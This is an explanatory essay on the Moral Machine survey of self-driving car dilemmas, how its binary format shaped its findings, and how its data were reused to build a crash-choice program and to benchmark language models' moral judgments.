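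Self-selection could create a correlation if it worked differently in different countries. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters, with a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. In the *Nature* article, Awad and colleagues suggest that people who regularly encounter inequality may absorb it into their moral preferences. In the supplementary information, they offer another explanation: high-status people may be over-represented in the sample, especially in unequal countries. Respondents' own incomes made little difference to their choices in the individual analysis, so over-representation probably explains only part of the pattern.

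## How the answers and the question format were reused

Awad and colleagues offered their results to policymakers as information about public opinion. Some of the team also helped turn visitors' answers into a program that could choose a car's victims, and other researchers have since put the same scenarios to language models. All three uses rely on questions that offered only two options.

### Advice for policymakers

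Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin objected in *Nature* in 2019 that the experiment is no basis for policymaking. Awad and colleagues answered objections of this kind in 2020. As in their own *Nature* article, they do not ask policymakers to follow the public. But they think experts can use public opinion to break the tie when they disagree among themselves, and to prepare for friction when they decide against the public.

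As a tie-breaker, the survey has a modest role, but its result still has to favour the right option. If a panel were evenly split on whether cars may consider social status, the published effect would lead it to favour saving executives, even though visitors to the same site most often chose equal treatment on the status slider.

Other critics doubt that hypothetical answers predict what people would do in a crash. The team replies that it never wanted to predict this. It argues that drivers act on reflex, but cars are programmed in advance, so the relevant opinions are those people form when they have time to think. That is a good reply, but it is also a reason to ask people directly how cars should be programmed, as Bigman and Gray did.

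The team also explains that it deliberately limited each scene to two outcomes, because visitors who could have made the car stop safely would not have faced a difficult decision. This justifies leaving out a safe stop, but it is a poor reason for leaving out an option to treat people equally, since somebody still dies when age and gender play no part in the choice.

Awad and colleagues respond to the complaint that such crashes hardly ever happen by saying that the dilemmas represent small risks spread over many journeys. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but the second saves only one cyclist. The team accepts that answers about single crashes cannot settle how to divide the risk between groups, and regards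 them as a starting point for research on it.

Awad and colleagues are less cautious about differences between countries. They suggest that people in the Netherlands and Singapore would readily accept cars that put jaywalkers at a disadvantage, but that such cars might anger people in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom, where visitors had a weaker preference for sparing people who cross legally. The data give little support for this, because the preference was at least about 0.25 in every country the team compared. Even where it was weakest, visitors saved the law-abiding side in more than 60% of decisions.

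Some critics thought it was too early to regulate self-driving cars. The team replied that collecting opinions could take years, so it was not too early to do that. Germany, whose ethics code had rejected any distinction based on personal features, soon began legislating. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, a committee report on the government's autonomous driving bill, says the bill aimed to go beyond trials and allow driverless vehicles in regular operation, at first only in specified areas. The Road Traffic Act, as published by Haufe, now has a section on such vehicles.

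### From clicks to a program

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went beyond informing policymakers. The researchers, who included Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, used 18,254,285 decisions by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors to build a program that can choose between the outcomes of any crash. They intended it as a last resort, for cases where neither technical measures nor the law determines what the car should do. It works in four steps:

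1. **Describe the outcomes.** Each outcome x becomes a list of 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and how many there are in total.
2. **Learn each visitor's weights.** Every visitor gets a list of 23 weights, β. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, β·x. The model assumes that the visitor prefers outcome x to outcome z with probability Φ(β·x − β·z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if x scores 1 point more, it is 84%. The software looks for the weights that make the visitor's actual choices most likely.
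3. **Average the weights.** The program adds up all the visitors' weights for each feature and divides by the number of visitors.
4. **Pick the winner.** In a crash, the car calculates the score of each possible outcome with the average weights and takes the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model, the outcome that scores highest in the last step is also a winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the researchers did not have to choose among those rules.

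To check whether averaging loses information, they then compared the program's choice with a simulated vote among the individual visitors' models in 3,000 test cases. With two possible outcomes, the choices matched 98.2% of the time.

This does not show that the individual models were accurate. The software had to estimate 23 weights for each visitor from only about 14 decisions. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, 20 features and 30 decisions per voter, the program found the right winner among five options only 74.6% of the time. Many errors in the individual models should cancel out across 1.3 million voters, but errors that most voters share will not. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 decisions may be too few, and mention later work that improved the predictions by assuming that voters resemble each other.

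### Where equal treatment drops out

The program's first step handles impartial visitors poorly because its 23 features do not include whether the car swerves. A visitor who always let the car stay on course was following an impartial rule, but the program could only attribute those choices to the characters, the signals, the victims' position or chance.

The second step treats forced choices as evidence of preference. If a visitor saved the women in both gender scenarios only because the site required an answer, the software would tend to infer a preference for women.

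Suppose, though, that the software recorded everyone's views on gender perfectly. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 97.9% of participants given three options wanted cars to treat men and women equally. So 98 of 100 voters might give a man's death and a woman's death the same weight, while the other 2 consider the woman's death worse by 0.5 points. The average difference is (98 × 0 + 2 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.01 points. When a car has to hit either a man or a woman and nothing else differs, the man's death scores slightly better, so the car kills the man every time.

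The 98 voters wanted a rule against using gender, but the program treats them as if they don't mind which way the decision goes. They make the average difference very small, and the program ignores its size.

Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives. They also want ethical or legal principles to override their system as people agree on them. A legislator could therefore delete the gender features, and the program would need another way to break the resulting ties, such as choosing at random. But the ban on using gender would have to come from outside the data, even if nearly all the voters supported it.

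In this example, a tiny minority gets its way because everyone else appears to have no opinion. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine what happens to a minority when both sides have opinions. They model two groups, each with a single set of weights shared by all its members, and measure how often the minority prevails when the groups disagree. The minority always prevails in a smaller share of these cases than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups' views move apart.

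For example, if a 30% minority disagrees with the majority about half of all cases, the model implies that the minority will win about 26% of the disputes. If they disagree about five cases in six, it will win only 12.5%. This could matter for age, where sizeable groups want different things.

These figures apply when people answer honestly. If the groups know how the program works, the majority can exaggerate its differences from the minority until the average matches what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group could do better by changing its answers. If the groups are close in size and have nearly opposite views, there may be no stable outcome. Moral Machine visitors probably didn't answer strategically, but they might if a government announced that their answers would be used to program real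 cars.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority would then win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Picking one voter at random and following that person's preferences would make lying pointless and give the minority its proportional share, but it would ignore every other voter and leave a great deal to chance.

### Choosing the principles first

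Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the same survey but decided beforehand which considerations could count. They chose six principles:

- Save as many lives as possible, including animals.
- Save as many human lives as possible.
- Save as many years of human life as possible.
- Sacrifice the passengers rather than pedestrians.
- Sacrifice the passengers rather than pedestrians, and if that is impossible, do not swerve.
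- Save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

The researchers ignored status, gender and fitness because none of these principles distinguishes between people by those traits. Age still counted under the third principle, for which they assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Saving a child therefore gained 75 years and saving an elderly person 25, so one child counted as much as three elderly people.

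Kuilman and colleagues calculated how often each of 51,122 visitors had followed each principle. They then gave the principles seats in an imaginary 100-member parliament, in proportion to their average support. In one voting method they tried, each member gives an outcome 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 used when the member's principle doesn't apply.

The parliament differs most clearly from the averaging program when a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man of the same age, with both on foot and no signal. Only the fifth of the six principles applies, and under it the car should not swerve. The parliament would therefore let the car stay on course, and would do the same if the man and woman changed places. With the averaged weights in the earlier example, the car would kill the man in both cases.

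So the same survey answers can lead to a car that ignores gender or one that always acts on it, depending on what researchers count. But Kuilman and colleagues' approach does not reveal what impartial visitors wanted. If a visitor to a gender scenario saved women who happened to be crossing legally, that choice counted as support for the sixth principle, whatever the motive. The researchers also warn that their results depend heavily on how they formulated the principles, and they recommend caution in using such a system.

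### Language models as respondents

In 2023, Takemoto rebuilt the scenario generator from the description in the *Nature* article's supplement and used it to question language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He generated 50,000 scenarios but used only 10,000 with GPT-4 because of the cost. The models could not see pictures, so he described in words who would die and who would survive in "Case 1" and "Case 2" of each scenario.

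Takemoto instructed the models to choose one of the two cases and excluded every other reply as invalid. This removed about 5% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 20% of those from a small version of Meta's Llama 2. A larger version gave almost no valid replies, so he left it out of the results.

Those refusals were not necessarily calls for equal treatment, since developers often train models to avoid sensitive questions. But an answer that a car should not choose between people by age or status would have been lost in the same way.

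From the valid replies, Takemoto calculated the same nine average effects as the original team. He then measured how far each model was from the Moral Machine's visitors, much as the original team had measured the distance between countries:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones. The two GPT models came closest, and PaLM 2, a Google model, was furthest away.

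*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the test to 75 model configurations, ranging from 270 million to a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models tended to be closer to the human averages. The distance was roughly proportional to size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was greater among smaller models.

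Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Takemoto interprets this pattern as an improvement in moral judgment, but that interpretation depends on whether the human averages are a good target.

### What a short distance rewards

Based on the published effects, a model that matches the visitors exactly on six dimensions but gives no weight to gender, fitness or status would be at a distance of √(0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²) = 0.40 from them. Status accounts for three quarters of the sum under the square root. Despite the slider result, the model could improve its score considerably by saving executives over homeless people as often as visitors did.

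*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested three models and found that GPT-4o was the closest to the human averages, at a distance of 0.85.

These researchers also told the models to answer as particular kinds of people. GPT-4o favoured people of high status when it played a conservative and people of low status when it played a progressive. Its distance from human respondents with the same politics was 0.90 as a conservative and 1.16 as a progressive. If people want cars to ignore status, both versions of GPT-4o were wrong, but a model scores well on the distance measure if it favours people of high status about as strongly as the visitors did.

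Takemoto noticed a similar conflict in 2023. Most of the models he tested favoured women more strongly than people did, and he pointed out that this goes against established norms of equal treatment, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the German ethics code. The distance measure does not account for those norms, so it would penalise a model for having no preference between men and women, as well as for having too strong a preference.

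The measure also penalises models for being consistent. Visitors saved humans over pets in about 79% of decisions, an effect of 0.58. A model that always saved the humans would have an effect of 1, which is 0.42 above the visitors' effect. To match visitors exactly, it would have to save the pets about one time in five. But the visitors' figure reflects disagreements between people, competing concerns such as jaywalking and probably some careless clicks, and there is no obvious reason why a single car should reproduce this mixture.

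Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, defend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of a population's. They argue that if many people consult the same model, giving them all the same confident answer hides reasonable disagreement. In their tests on kidney allocation, people chose the less popular patient in about 17% of decisions, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6%. Their argument is convincing for a model that advises people on contested questions, but less so for a program that controls a car.

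Changing the score does not solve the problem of measuring impartiality. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) reports how often a model chose one type of character over the other. An impartial model should score about 50% on gender, but if the scenarios were balanced, so would a model that always kept the car on course, always picked the first case, or answered at random.

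Readers also cannot infer a model's reasons from its scores. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved less fit people, it often answered that fewer people would die, although both groups were the same size. It gave the same explanation after saving the smaller of two groups. Some apparent moral preferences in these tests may therefore be errors in reading or counting.

### Giving models other answers

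In a pilot study of altruism for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), models could favour themselves, favour others or choose a third, balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time.

Andric needed a test that would show differences between models, so each question in the main study had only two options. The study presented 24 models with 17 situations, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it. The models chose the more generous option 65.6% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 85%.

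Removing the balanced option made sense for comparing models. But the 65.6% figure measures what models advise when they cannot give the answer they all preferred in the pilot, much as the Moral Machine's gender effect was measured in people who could not ask for equal treatment. The pilot does not show whether the models valued balance or had only learned to avoid taking sides.

Language models do not accept every kind of third answer so readily. Dickerson and colleagues gave them 14 of the kidney scenarios from McElfresh and colleagues' experiments. People had chosen to flip a coin in 30% of their answers when that option was available. The models almost never did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped a coin more often than the others, but still much less often than people. When the researchers replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information",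 most models still picked a patient.

Perhaps the models treated balance, but not a coin toss, as good advice. Bigman and Gray's participants likewise accepted "treat equally" more often than an answer that stated what the car would do. But the two model studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, including coin flips. The models had never flipped a coin before this training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

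Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave both people and models dilemmas with two options and with four. They wrote 307 dilemmas based on film plots and on situations that AI systems might face. Each began with two conflicting options. The four-option version added a compromise, which kept something important from both sides, and a "reframed" option, which changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone left out of the original options. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma.

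People and models often abandoned the original options when given others, and the compromise was generally the most popular choice. But the models' answers depended greatly on who had written the new options.

| Who was choosing | Chose a new option written by people | Chose a new option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Language models (average of 15) | 41.0% | 82.0% |

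Picking at random would select one of the two new options 50% of the time, so people's preference for them was fairly modest. The models chose the new options less often than chance when people had written them and much more often when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of this gap. The other models showed almost the same gap as GPT-5, so it did not come simply from GPT-5 favouring its own options. GPT-5's options may have been better written or sounded more like the answers language models usually give.

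The new options were least popular in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a preference for decisive action when people are in danger. A car crash also involves safety, but its two outcomes don't allow this kind of compromise.
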